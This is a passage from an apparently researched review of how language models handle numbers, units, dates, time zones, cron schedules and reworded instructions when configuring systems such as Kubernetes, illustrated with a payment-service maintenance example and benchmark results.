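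Even the corrected scores understate how well the Qwen systems handled the numbers. The 8-bit version of Qwen3.5-9B reached the response length limit before answering in 110 cases. These cases are failures, but not misreadings, and excluding them raises its score from 88.6% to 99.6%.

Counting format errors as misreadings would therefore rank these systems almost backwards. Mistral Small 4 would seem very bad at scientific notation, even though it nearly always had the right value, while the far more dangerous "3630 meters" would pass the format test. In a data centre, software that can't parse a number normally rejects the file. The change then does not happen and somebody sees an error message, whereas a well-formed wrong number takes effect.

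### Frontier models, with and without help

Ni sorts the numerical failures of language models into four groups. The quality of a model's answers may change when only the numbers in a problem change, or when the problem includes an irrelevant number. Models may compare decimals incorrectly, as with 9.11 and 9.9. They may fail on numbers longer than those they trained on. They also do worse on some operations than others: they omit the minus sign when subtracting a larger number from a smaller one, and division is the hardest of the basic operations. Operators have most reason to worry about irrelevant numbers, since logs are full of them, and about length, since a memory size in bytes often has nine digits or more.

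Ni also tested three leading models of early 2026 on Number Cookbook, a set of basic tasks such as comparing, converting and adding numbers. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one, for numbers of ordinary length and for longer ones.

| Model | Ordinary length | Longer numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
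| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Gemini 3 handled long numbers much better with reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. But reasoning used about 21 times as many tokens and made the model slightly worse at numbers of ordinary length.

These scores may be unreliable. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with varied numbers, Ni reports 96.8% for GPT-5.4 but 75.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 26.4% for Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning. Yet leading models score above 95% on the problems it is based on, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better on a version with an extra clause, which should be harder. Some of the low scores may reflect format errors like those in Atta-Duncan's study. Ni's review is also a single-author preprint, and its reference list still contains a reminder to verify a citation before submission.

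Finding a number in a long list has probably become easier for the best models. In *Exposing Numeracy Gaps*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions, such as where a given number first appears in a list. DeepSeek-V3 was right 47.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Ni reports that on list questions from the same benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 33.9%. The two studies did not use identical questions, so the comparison is rough.

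For work that has to be exact, Ni recommends that the model write a short program and let a conventional interpreter run it, because the interpreter doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, however long the numbers are. Ni compared direct answers with extended reasoning but not with code, so the review doesn't measure how much code would improve the same models' results. The model still has to choose the numbers, units and formula when it writes code, so Ni advises users to check the formula before they trust the result.

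### Wrong values in tool calls

Agents and many translators pass numbers on through tool calls. The model names a function and fills in its arguments, such as a city, a date or an amount, and other software runs the function.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) checked the arguments that agents used in simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tasks. It compared each executed call with the request instead of asking another model whether the answer looked right. Among seven older commercial models, the share of tasks with correct arguments ranged from 5.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 80.0% for o3-mini, with DeepSeek-V3 at 73.9%.

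Most of the failures probably came from missing or invalid tool calls rather than misread values. For every model, the share of tasks with correct arguments was at most about four percentage points below the share with the right tool calls. The test setup contributed to the failures because the prompt did not list the argument names, so models had to guess them. Some wrote "duration" where the tool expected "duration_minutes". Gemini 2.0 Flash usually wrote its final answer together with the tool call, and the software then stopped before running the call.

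Gurram also measured how a wrong value affects the result. In each of 1,085 pairs of runs, a model did the same task twice, and in one run the software secretly changed an argument of the first call to another valid value, such as replacing London with Manchester or moving a date by 180 days. The share of wrong results rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the changed runs where the tools gave no error message, 71.0% of results were wrong, compared with 26.3% for the same tasks without the change.

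The agents could have noticed that the reply was about the wrong city and repeated the call, but they rarely did. In 286 pairs, the change turned a correct result into a wrong one, and in 157 of these the agent never made the call with the right argument. Newer models may be better at noticing, and a real cluster would give different feedback from a simulated weather service. Still, the experiment is a reason not to rely on an agent to discover its own wrong number from a tool's reply.

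Stricter output rules prevent some errors. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, studied code that calls online services such as Slack and Google Calendar. In their earlier tests, models got most of these calls wrong by choosing the wrong service address, leaving out required arguments or inventing arguments that don't exist. The researchers then used constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the service's published rules. Illegal addresses and arguments disappeared, and the share of fully correct calls roughly tripled on average when the models wrote the whole call. But constrained decoding can't catch a model that asks for 10 copies instead of 12 if the rules allow both.

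### The memory setting in the payment-service instruction

The operator in the example instruction wants 512 MiB of memory for each of 12 copies, which is 512 × 1,048,576 = 536,870,912 bytes. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a number without a suffix is also valid and counts bytes, so a slip in the suffix can produce three other settings:

| Setting | Bytes | Share of the intended amount |
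| --- | --- | --- |
| 512Mi | 536,870,912 | 100% |
| 512M | 512,000,000 | 95.4% |
| 512 | 512 | About a millionth |
| 512m | 0.512 | About a billionth |

Published error rates for unit conversion don't show how often a model would make these mistakes. Atta-Duncan's problems involve everyday units such as metres and litres, where conversions use powers of ten, whereas mebibytes and megabytes differ by a factor of 1.048576. The suffix "m" is also easy to misuse for memory, because it is correct and common for processor time, which is usually set next to memory in the same file. People make such mistakes too. Red Hat's support page *Nonsensical values in Kubernetes "requests" and "limits"* describes how users can set memory to "200m" or request "4G" of processor, which means four billion cores.

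"512M" is the hardest of the three mistakes to notice. If it is the request, the scheduler sets aside 24,870,912 bytes too few for each copy. Over 12 copies the shortfall is about 298 million bytes, a little more than half of what one copy should have. The service may run normally until a node is short of memory. A copy that uses more than its request is then a likely candidate for eviction. If "512M" is the limit, a copy that uses 520 million bytes is under the limit the operator intended but over the limit in the file. The operating system may kill it, but only when it detects memory pressure, so the fault could first appear on the busiest day.

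If "512m" were the request, the scheduler would treat each copy as needing almost no memory. It could put all 12 on a node that has no room for them, and every copy would exceed its request as soon as it started. If "512m" were the limit, the copies would presumably fail immediately, because no program can run in half a byte. If the file contains only a limit, Kubernetes normally uses the same figure for the request, so one wrong letter corrupts both settings. A rule that sets a sensible minimum would catch "512" and "512m" but not "512M", which is an ordinary amount of memory.

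## How often do models get times, dates and deadlines wrong?

The payment-service instruction gives a start time and a duration but no end time, so the model has to calculate when the 90 minutes end. New York's clocks jump from 02:00 to 03:00 on 14 March 2027, so adding 90 minutes to 01:30 gives an end time that is an hour too early. Clock changes are rare, but operators' requests often include dates, deadlines and recurring jobs, and a model that handles one of these well may handle another badly.

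### The end of the 90 minutes

New York is five hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) in winter and four hours behind in summer. UTC has no clock changes, so converting two local times to UTC gives the actual time between them.

| New York clock | UTC | Minutes since the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 01:30 | 06:30 | 0 |
| 01:59 | 06:59 | 29 |
| 03:00 | 07:00 | 30 |
| 04:00 | 08:00 | 90 |

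The service therefore needs its 12 copies until 04:00. A model that simply adds 90 minutes to 01:30 gets 03:00 and ends the protection after 30 minutes. The error is easy to miss because 03:00 is a valid time and the sum looks right.

Timestamps often include the offset from UTC, and changing one digit of the offset here shifts the time by an hour. "04:00-04:00" means 04:00 in summer time, which is the correct end. "03:00-05:00" is the same moment written in winter time, so software would handle it correctly even though clocks in New York would show 04:00. "03:00-04:00" is an hour too early.

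Other misreadings cause larger errors. If the model takes 01:30 as UTC, the protection runs from 20:30 to 22:00 on Saturday in New York, ending three and a half hours before the operator wanted it to begin. Some local times are invalid or ambiguous because of clock changes. If the operator had written 02:15, the model should have objected, because that time does not exist on 14 March. On 7 November 2027, when the clocks go back, 01:30 occurs twice, so a 90-minute protection would end at 02:00 if it started at the first 01:30 and at 03:00 if it started at the second.

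### Clock changes and time zones

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduces CivilTime-Bench, a test of calculations with local clock time. It covers skipped and repeated hours, time zones such as Kathmandu's (5 hours 45 minutes ahead of UTC), the international date line, working days, week numbers, relative dates and intervals. A program generated 10,000 test questions, and GPT-5 Pro wrote another 500 to resemble everyday requests about schedules, logs and billing. Three people checked those 500 and worked out the answers independently.

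An answer must take one of five forms: a timestamp with its UTC offset, a date or week label, a pair of timestamps for a clock time that occurs twice, an interval, or the word "ABSTAIN" if no valid answer exists. The scoring program extracts the answer, tidies its format (for instance by adding missing seconds) and compares it with the reference, and an answer that is off by a minute counts as wrong.

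The table shows results on the 500 naturalistic questions. The models first got a minimal prompt and then one that explained the five forms and the main conventions. The last column gives the share of answers that had a valid form but were wrong.

| Model | Correct, minimal prompt | Correct, forms explained | Valid form but wrong, forms explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2% | 73.0% | 22.0% |
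| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8% | 63.0% | 36.4% |
| Phi-4 | 28.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.0% | 20.8% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.2% | 13.2% | 51.0% |

A seventh model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly repeated the minimal prompt instead of answering, so its score of 0% doesn't measure how well it handles time. Formatting errors also explain some of the other low scores in the first column. But models often got the time wrong even when the format was right. After the prompt explained the forms, Gemma always used a valid one, yet about seven in ten of its answers were still incorrect. GPT-5-nano was the best model overall but struggled with skipped hours, which were the problem in the payment-service instruction.

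These scores are a poor guide to how well the best models would do. GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are among the smallest and cheapest versions of their families, and the open models have only 7 to 14 billion parameters. The tests also limited answers to 128 tokens where the software allowed it, which is enough for a timestamp but leaves little room to work out the answer. The Qwen systems in Atta-Duncan's unit test typically wrote more than that.

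The effect of this limit on GPT-5-nano, a reasoning model, is unclear because *When 1+1 ≠ 2* does not report whether hidden reasoning counted towards the 128 tokens. The model gave validly formed answers to about 95% of the questions, so the limit can't often have cut it off before it answered, but it may have shortened its reasoning.

The researchers also trained open models on 60,011 program-generated questions. On new questions from the same program, the four models with usable results scored between 74.6% and 86.6%. On the naturalistic questions, the three with usable results scored between 36.6% and 45.2%. Two of these three, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1, had scored higher without the training when the prompt included eight worked examples (46.4% and 42.2%). The models probably learned the program's phrasing as well as the calendar rules, and the phrasing didn't help on the naturalistic questions.

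Inconsistent reference answers may explain a little of the drop. The reference answers to the 25 naturalistic questions about week numbers are dates, while those to the program-generated ones are labels such as "2020-W53". But these 25 questions are only 5% of the set, and the trained models' scores fell by 36 to 47 points. The program-generated questions about ambiguous clock times have a more serious flaw. In 964 of these 1,134 test questions, the reference answer gives the same moment twice instead of two different ones, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can handle a repeated hour.

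### Ordinary dates

Most dates in operators' requests don't involve clock changes. *PRIMETIME* (Gaere and von Wangenheim, 2025) tested three simpler skills: reading a date and time in an unusual format, adding 250 days to a date, and deciding whether 250 days of preparation would fit before a deadline. Each score in the table comes from 100 questions. The ranges show the worst and best scores across eight or nine prompts, some of which included examples or asked for step-by-step working.

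| Model | Reading a date | Adding 250 days | Meeting a deadline (guessing: 50%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 89–98% | 88–97% | 60–86% |
| GPT-5-mini | 89–94% | 91–95% | 97–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–90% | 71–100% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | not in the results | 24–100% | 99–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 70–92% | 67–85% | 50–99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not in the results | not in the results | 54–100% |
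| GPT-4o mini | 62–75% | 22–30% | 41–48% |

The reading test was deliberately hard, with dates such as "2026/31/Mar, 19:34" and years up to 9999. The best of six conventional date-reading programs scored only 36%. Models handle varied formats better than these programs, just as they recognised many more wordings than keyword matching did in the Kubernetes prototype. However, Gaere and von Wangenheim scored generously, accepting an answer if any timestamp in it was correct, whereas production software needs a single, unambiguous value.

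Addition is trivial for a conventional program but not for a language model. When models added incorrectly, their answers were typically more than 100 days off the correct date. If someone checks, an error that large is easier to notice than one of a day or an hour.

The order of day and month also causes errors, because 03/07/2023 can mean 3 July or 7 March in English. Gaere and von Wangenheim avoided the problem by writing the month as a word or abbreviation. The operator in the example also wrote out the month, in "Sunday 14 March 2027", and included the weekday, which lets a program check the date.

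Tokenisation could also cause errors, since tokenisers often cut dates into several pieces. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 20 models on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events in five languages, and measured how badly each tokeniser broke up the dates. In Hausa, a language with little training text, the worse the tokeniser broke up dates, the less accurate the model tended to be at date arithmetic (a correlation of −0.97). In English the correlation was only −0.17, so operators who write in English should have less reason to worry about this.

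The accuracy scores in the same study are hard to interpret. GPT-4o got 54.3% of the English questions right, averaged over the three tasks, while Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters got 63.7%. The prompts did not ask for step-by-step working. Some English questions included dates such as 03/07/2023, which means 3 July in the benchmark but 7 March to an American reader. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and it agreed with human graders 87% of the time.

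Operators sometimes give a date indirectly, for example by referring to "the week after the last release". Wang and Dong (2026), in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, compared indirect and explicit dates in 600 puzzles. Each puzzle lists several clues, such as a historical event, a weekday and a season, and asks for every date that fits them all. GPT-5 solved 55.3% without tools, and no other model exceeded 37%. When explicit dates replaced the indirect clues, GPT-5 solved 84.7%. The puzzles are more intricate than most operators' requests, and one of the researchers, using a web browser, solved about 80% of a sample of 30. Still, the gap between indirect and explicit dates matches the one Ahmed and colleagues found between looked-up and stated values in Kubernetes requests.

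### Deadlines

To answer a deadline question, a model must compare two times and say no if it is too late. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (Marín, 2025) tested this with eight short scenarios. In one, protocol gives a hazardous-materials team 20 minutes to respond to a chemical spill, the alert went out 25 minutes ago, and the model must say whether the team can still respond in time. The deadline had passed in half the scenarios. The models tested had 2.8 to 8 billion parameters.

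Three of the models answered every question correctly when the prompt was conversational. Marín then used a more structured prompt that required a yes or no answer.

| Model | Conversational prompt | Structured prompt | Fall in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 100% | 75.0% | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 62.5% | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 100% | 37.5% | 62.5 |

Marín concludes that the models recognised familiar phrasing and did not really compare the times. But with eight scenarios, these falls amount to two, three and five answers, and the models' output was partly random, so some answers might have changed on a second run anyway. Marín also changed the scoring along with the prompt. The program that extracted the answers was flexible in the first experiment and strict in the second, so it may have rejected some correct answers because of their format. A 200-token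 limit may also have lowered the scores, particularly for the DeepSeek model, which is built to reason at length before answering and whose score fell the most.

Some of the other figures are inconsistent. Marín reports that two models, Jamba 1.5 and RWKV-6, answered yes to every question, including those where it was too late, yet scored 0%. They should have scored 50%, because yes was the right answer for the four deadlines that were still open. The failure he describes would still be dangerous in an operator, because a model that always recommends action will approve a change after its maintenance window has closed.

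### Can next-token prediction teach a model to respect deadlines?

Marín draws a much broader conclusion from these results, that models cannot reliably learn to respect time limits by predicting the next token of ordinary text. He argues that a model receives time as separate tokens, whereas time is continuous and animals track it with dedicated brain circuits. He also argues that texts describing an urgent situation usually recommend action and rarely say that it is too late, so a model trained on them learns to recommend action without checking the time. His last reason is that the network has no component that tracks the current time and compares it with the deadline. Marín therefore considers language models an unacceptable risk in time-critical applications unless symbolic reasoning modules support them.

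The argument from continuity is weak, because conventional software also stores times as discrete numbers and checks a deadline by comparing two of them. Some evidence also suggests that next-token prediction gives models an ordered representation of time. Bhatia and colleagues used simple linear formulas to try to recover the day, month and year of a date from each model's internal values. The better this worked overall, the better the model tended to do on English questions about time (a correlation of 0.77). This correlation does not prove that models use the representation, and putting calendar dates in order is different from working out the minutes left before a deadline.

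Marín's suggestion about training texts is more plausible, but the fault would then lie in the texts, which developers can change, rather than in next-token prediction. His experiment supports this reading. After he trained five models on 200 made-up deadline examples, four improved by 12.5 to 37.5 points, although Phi-3-mini lost 25.

Gaere and von Wangenheim obtained a much larger improvement by training small Qwen 2.5 models on deadline questions from their own generator. Before training, the four instruction-tuned versions did no better than guessing. Afterwards all four, including one with only 1.5 billion parameters, answered 99.3% correctly. This is strong evidence that such models can learn to check a deadline, but the task was narrow, because every question involved 250 days and used the same prompt template. In a related experiment on addition, a model with 0.5 billion parameters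 learned to add exactly 250 days perfectly from 50,000 examples. When the number of days could be anything from 1 to 10,000, it was right only 12.3% of the time after a million examples.

Several newer models do well at deadlines without special training. Gemini 3 Flash Preview got at least 99 of 100 questions right with every prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% when the prompt asked it to show its working, but between 54% and 68%, little better than guessing, when the prompt did not. This suggests that some models can compare the dates but need to write out the steps first, so an operator who asks such a model for only a yes or no may get a guess.

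Marín's point about the missing component is the hardest to answer, because a language model has no clock of its own. His prompts include the elapsed time, and Gaere and von Wangenheim's prompts give both dates. An agent that spends an hour repairing a cluster has to check the time again, because its first reading is an hour old. None of these studies tests whether agents do that. A model can read a clock by calling a tool, though, so it doesn't need a new architecture for that.

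### Leaving the calculation to a date library

When a model uses a date library, it has to understand the request and choose the right function, and conventional code does the arithmetic. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a test that gives agents three such functions, which add days to a date, count the days between two dates and find the weekday. The functions correctly count 14 days from 25 February to 10 March 2024, a leap year. But they work only with whole days, so they could not work out when the operator's 90 minutes end.

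A general programming language can, if the model writes the right code. In Python, the obvious version gives the naive answer:

```
ny = ZoneInfo("America/New_York")
start = datetime(2027, 3, 14, 1, 30, tzinfo=ny)

start + timedelta(minutes=90)                    # 03:00, wrong

end = start.astimezone(timezone.utc) + timedelta(minutes=90)
end.astimezone(ny)                               # 04:00, correct
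```

Python's standard library can look up New York's clock change that night, but when code adds minutes to a local time, the library moves the clock reading forward and ignores the missing hour. To get the correct time, the code has to convert the start time to UTC, add the 90 minutes and convert the result back. Both versions run without an error message, so a model that writes the first one gets no sign of the mistake.

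Tests of models that write code for such tasks have had mixed results. *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (2025) studied how well models turn time expressions in a text into exact intervals. Models that described the interval in a small programming language scored more than 10 points higher than models that gave it directly. But the average score of six commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, was only 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models had to find the expressions in the text as well as interpret them, and a common mistake was to include too many or too few words in an expression.

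Wang and Dong let GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 run code while solving their date puzzles. On the puzzles with indirect clues, GPT-5 did worse with code than without it. GPT-4.1 improved when it could also search the web, but still did not do as well as it did with explicit dates. Code can count days and check weekdays, but it can't supply the date of an event the model failed to find. Wang and Dong didn't adapt the standard tools to the task, so a better-designed system might do better. In the payment-service instruction, the operator has supplied every fact except the rule for New York's clocks, which the library contains.

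### Recurring jobs

Operators use cron expressions to schedule repeated work, such as nightly backups, and Kubernetes accepts them too. A standard expression has five fields, for the minute, hour, day of the month, month and weekday, and an asterisk means "any". For example, `30 1 * * 0` starts a job at 01:30 every Sunday.

Researchers seem to have published little or nothing on how accurately models write these expressions, although some agents already schedule their own work. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent that creates and changes its own recurring jobs through a tool with structured parameters. By default, the system allows at most 20 autonomous cycles and 500,000 tokens an hour, and skips further jobs until the hour is over. These limits help when a job runs too often, but they don't stop a job from running at the wrong time.

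The payment-service instruction shows how easily a cron expression can go wrong. The format has no field for the year or a duration, so a model would need one job to start the protection and another to end it. Somebody would have to delete both jobs afterwards.

| Expression | When the job runs |
| --- | --- |
| `30 1 14 3 *` | 01:30 on 14 March, every year |
| `30 1 14 3 0` | 01:30 on 14 March and on every Sunday in March |
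| `0 4 14 3 *` | 04:00 on 14 March, every year |
| `4 0 14 3 *` | 00:04 on 14 March, every year |

When an expression restricts both the day of the month and the weekday, standard cron runs the job if either one matches. The second expression is therefore not a more careful version of the first, although it looks like one because it includes the weekday that the operator mentioned.

The five fields also don't include a time zone. Kubernetes has a separate setting for it, and if the model omits that setting, the job uses the time zone of the program that starts it. If that time zone is UTC, `30 1 14 3 *` runs at 20:30 on Saturday in New York.

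The last expression in the table results when a model swaps the minute and hour of the job that ends the protection. The swapped time is valid but falls 86 minutes before the protection begins, so the 12 copies keep running until somebody notices. The same swap in the starting job would give an hour of 30, which the software would reject.

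## Does a model act the same way when an instruction is reworded or repeated?

Two operators rarely phrase a request the same way. One might write "keep at least 12 copies of the payment service running", and another "never let the payment service drop below 12 copies". Both set the same minimum, so they should produce the same setting every time. A language model accepts any wording, but its answer can depend on the wording it gets. Conventional software largely avoids this problem by accepting commands only in a fixed format.

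If equivalent wordings can have different effects, a successful test of one is weak evidence about the others, and nobody can test them all in advance. Similarly, if repeating an instruction can change the result, one successful run is weak evidence about the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that flight software and reactor protection systems have to respond deterministically, because a good average is of little use when the next run is unpredictable.

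*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats rewording and repetition as separate questions, and a system can handle one well and the other badly. The Kubernetes prototype reuses its stored answer when a hint is repeated, so repetition can't change the result, but it sends a reworded hint to the model as a new query.

### How a paired test works

To measure the effect of wording, researchers give a model two versions of each problem and compare the results problem by problem, because average scores can miss changes. If, out of 100 problems, a model solves only problems 1 to 50 in one wording and only problems 51 to 100 in the other, it scores 50% both times, although every result has changed.

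The two outputs should both meet the instruction's constraints, but they can differ, since several schedules may satisfy the same instruction. For the payment-service instruction, a tester could collect twenty phrasings and check whether each one leads to a minimum of 12 copies, 512 MiB per copy and an end time of 04:00. The tester would also need to know how much the results vary when the wording stays the same, because models often choose their tokens partly at random.

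### Scheduling problems in several versions

Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, ran paired tests on scheduling problems with thirteen models. They took 1,132 problems from established collections, which cover running jobs on machines, planning projects with limited resources, assigning nurses to shifts and timetabling university courses. A program used templates to describe each problem in English. It could change the order of the constraints, the phrasing and the theme (jobs on machines might become film scenes at crew stations) without changing the underlying problem. Two people compared 100 of the texts with the original problems and found no errors.

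Another program then checked whether each schedule was feasible, meaning it broke no hard constraints. With all three kinds of variation on, GPT-5.5 produced feasible schedules for 55.9% of the problems. Gemini 3 Flash Preview came second with 29.5%, and all thirteen models averaged 15.2%.

A model can interpret every constraint correctly and still fail to find a schedule that satisfies them all, because the number of possible schedules grows enormously with the number of tasks. These figures therefore don't mean that GPT-5.5 misinterpreted 44% of the problems. The prompt made the search harder by forbidding tools, code and any text besides the schedule, so the models could not write out their reasoning in the answer. Some may have reasoned internally first, since Sharma and Sharma generally kept each model's default settings. Different defaults might partly explain why GPT-5.4 reached only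 3.7%.

The results for different problem sizes also suggest that the main difficulty was searching for a schedule. In one group of project plans, GPT-5.5 solved 57% of the smallest problems but only 4% of the largest, although both were worded from the same templates. In a side experiment on a subset of 470 problems, models wrote a program to find the schedule instead of writing the schedule themselves, and GPT-5.4's share of feasible schedules rose from 8.5% to 39.6%. On the subset's 100 problems about running jobs on machines, GPT-5.4 went from solving none to solving all of them, which it could hardly have done if it had misread them.

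The large number of constraints also lowers the scores. One group of project plans has an average of 740 constraints per problem, while an operator's sentence usually contains only a handful. If a model handled each constraint correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 740 right in only about 48% of cases (0.999^740).

### The effect of wording alone

To isolate the effect of the wording, Sharma and Sharma also gave the models a plain version of the same 470 problems, with the original labels and the constraints in their original order. The table compares the shares of schedules that were feasible.

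| Model | Plain version | Order, theme and phrasing varied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 52.1% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39.8% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.3% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.1% | 18.3% |
| Average of all thirteen | 26.1% | 21.5% |

The underlying problems are the same in both versions, so their difficulty can't explain these differences. GPT-5.5 solved 106 fewer problems in the varied version, and project plans account for 98 of them. It scored 98% in both versions on the problems about running jobs on machines, so a model that handles rewording in one kind of task may not handle it in another.

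Sharma and Sharma then varied order, theme and phrasing one at a time. Because many models almost never produced a feasible schedule, they counted the hard constraints broken per assignment (an assignment is, for example, one step of a job with its start time). Reordering the constraints changed this rate by a median of 0.045 across models, compared with 0.031 each for a new theme and new phrasing. Reordering affected Llama 4 Maverick most, with a median change of 0.116, or about six more or fewer broken constraints in a 50-step schedule. Some changes raised the rate and others lowered it, so they would largely have cancelled out in an average.

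As a baseline, the researchers made three random versions of 150 problems for each kind of variation and measured how much the results differed among them. The effect of reordering clearly exceeded this baseline for Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4. The effect of phrasing exceeded it only for Llama 4 Maverick, and the effect of theme did not exceed it for any model.

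Reordering therefore had the clearest effect, but this doesn't show that theme and phrasing have none. The baseline consists of reworded problems, so a model whose results fall within it may react just as much to a change from one new phrasing to another. Sharma and Sharma ran each prompt only once. They set the models to pick the most likely token every time, which should make the output repeatable, but rounding differences in the hardware can still change it. Some of the measured variation may therefore have appeared even if they had repeated an identical prompt.

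The single changes also don't explain GPT-5.5's large drop, from 84.0% to 61.5%. Its median change was zero for order, theme and phrasing, but a median can be zero even when almost half the results change. The drop amounts to fewer than a quarter of the problems, so it could easily leave the median at zero.

### From a list of facts to a conversation

In Marín's deadline test, scores fell when a structured prompt replaced a conversational one. Ding, Yan and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *TCP*, where models did somewhat worse on planning problems when the same facts came in a natural conversation.

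Each of the 600 problems describes two people who share the three tasks of a project. The model has to work out the earliest hour or day they can finish, given the order of the tasks, working hours in different time zones, breaks and days off. A program wrote each problem as a bare exchange between "Agent1" and "Agent2" about "Task A", "Task B" and "Task C", and found the answer by trying every possibility. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rewrote the exchange as a realistic conversation with names, project details and reasons for each constraint. The table shows the share of correct answers.

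| Model | Bare exchange | Realistic conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 87.2% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.5% | 62.0% |

In one problem, two colleagues plan a shock absorber for a toy truck. The project starts on Saturday 11 September and can finish on 14 September at the earliest. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the correct date for the bare exchange. Given the conversation, it scheduled the work to start on 7 September, the day the colleagues were talking, and answered 9 September, which is two days before the project starts.

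Ding and colleagues suggest that the extra detail distracted the model from the start date. But in the conversation they print, a speaker says only that the project starts "this Saturday", while the version without the extra detail gives the date. The model therefore had to work out a date it could otherwise have copied, and models also did worse with indirect dates in Wang and Dong's puzzles. In another conversation, a model converted the time zones correctly but scheduled the first task for 22:00 GMT on 20 October, two hours before the project could start. An agent that made this kind of mistake with a maintenance window would change a live system too early.

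Gemini 2.5 Flash also reasoned less about the conversations than about the bare exchanges, using an average of 5,993 tokens compared with 7,395. In one conversation, it gave all three tasks to the same person although the other was free to help, and the project finished 11 hours later than necessary. This was a planning error, because the model could have made it even if it understood every constraint.

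Some of the difference in scores may come from the rewriting. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 43 of the 600 conversations as not matching the original problem, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Five people then solved 50 randomly chosen problems and got the expected answer every time. But a sample of 50 could easily miss faults in a few per cent of the conversations, and the models' scores differed by only two to six points.

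### The same prompt, different schedules

Even an unchanged prompt can produce different results. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Workload Mapping and Scheduling* (Sharma and Kunkel, 2025) gave 21 models a single problem about a supercomputer with three nodes and four tasks. Task 1 takes three hours on the node with a graphics processor. Task 2 takes two hours and needs the output of Task 1. Task 3 takes five hours on the node with a solid-state drive. Task 4 takes four hours and needs the output of Tasks 2 and 3.

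Tasks 2 and 3 can both finish after five hours, so the best plan depends on how long their data takes to move. If Task 4 runs on the same node as Task 3, it waits only for Task 2's 5 gigabytes, which take 20 seconds at 2 gigabits per second. The workload then finishes after 9 hours and 20 seconds. On any other node, Task 4 waits 80 seconds for Task 3's 20 gigabytes.

Three models, o3-mini, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the best plan and met all the constraints. Seven others also met all the constraints, and six of them gave a total of 9 hours, 1 minute and 20 seconds, only a minute longer than the best plan. That is how long the workload takes if Task 4 runs on another node. Sharma and Kunkel also count totals of 9 hours, 9 hours 4 seconds and 9 hours 8 seconds as near-optimal. But these are shorter than the best plan's total, which is impossible for a valid plan, so the three models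 that gave them must have omitted or miscalculated a data transfer.

When the researchers repeated an identical prompt, the schedule or its total time sometimes changed. They had set the models to choose tokens with moderate randomness. They don't report how often the results changed, and one small problem would be too little to establish a reliable error rate anyway. They had also rewritten the prompt after a simpler version led to incomplete answers, so the models might do worse with an operator's own wording.

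### The chance of succeeding every time

To put a number on repeated success, researchers use a measure called pass^k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define it as the probability that all of k independent attempts at the same task succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the formula is:

```
pass^k = p^k
```

An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has about a 66% chance (0.95^8) of succeeding eight times in a row. If it did the same job every night, its chance of going 30 nights without a failure would be about 21%.

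A similarly named measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 95% chance of success, the probability that at least one of eight succeeds is practically 100%. Pass@k is more useful to a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but pass^k matters more when an agent changes a live system, because its failed attempts may already have done damage.

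The average success rate is not enough to calculate pass^k. Suppose one agent succeeds 95% of the time at every task, while another always succeeds at 95 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other five. Both average 95%, but pass^8 is 66% for the first agent and 95% for the second. Milletarì and Kundu therefore calculate pass^k for each task and average the results. An operator can keep the second agent away from the five tasks it always fails, but can't predict when the first agent will fail.

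A small number of runs gives only a rough estimate. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, raising 90% to the eighth power gives a pass^8 of 43%, but this method tends to overestimate. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of eight runs from the ten that contain no failure. Only 9 of the 45 sets leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 20%.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. If an agent reuses notes from an earlier failed attempt, it may repeat the same mistake, which makes later attempts more likely to fail too. Repeating a prompt is also a poor way to detect misreadings, because a model can make the same error every time, such as writing "512M" instead of "512Mi".

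### Measurements of agent consistency

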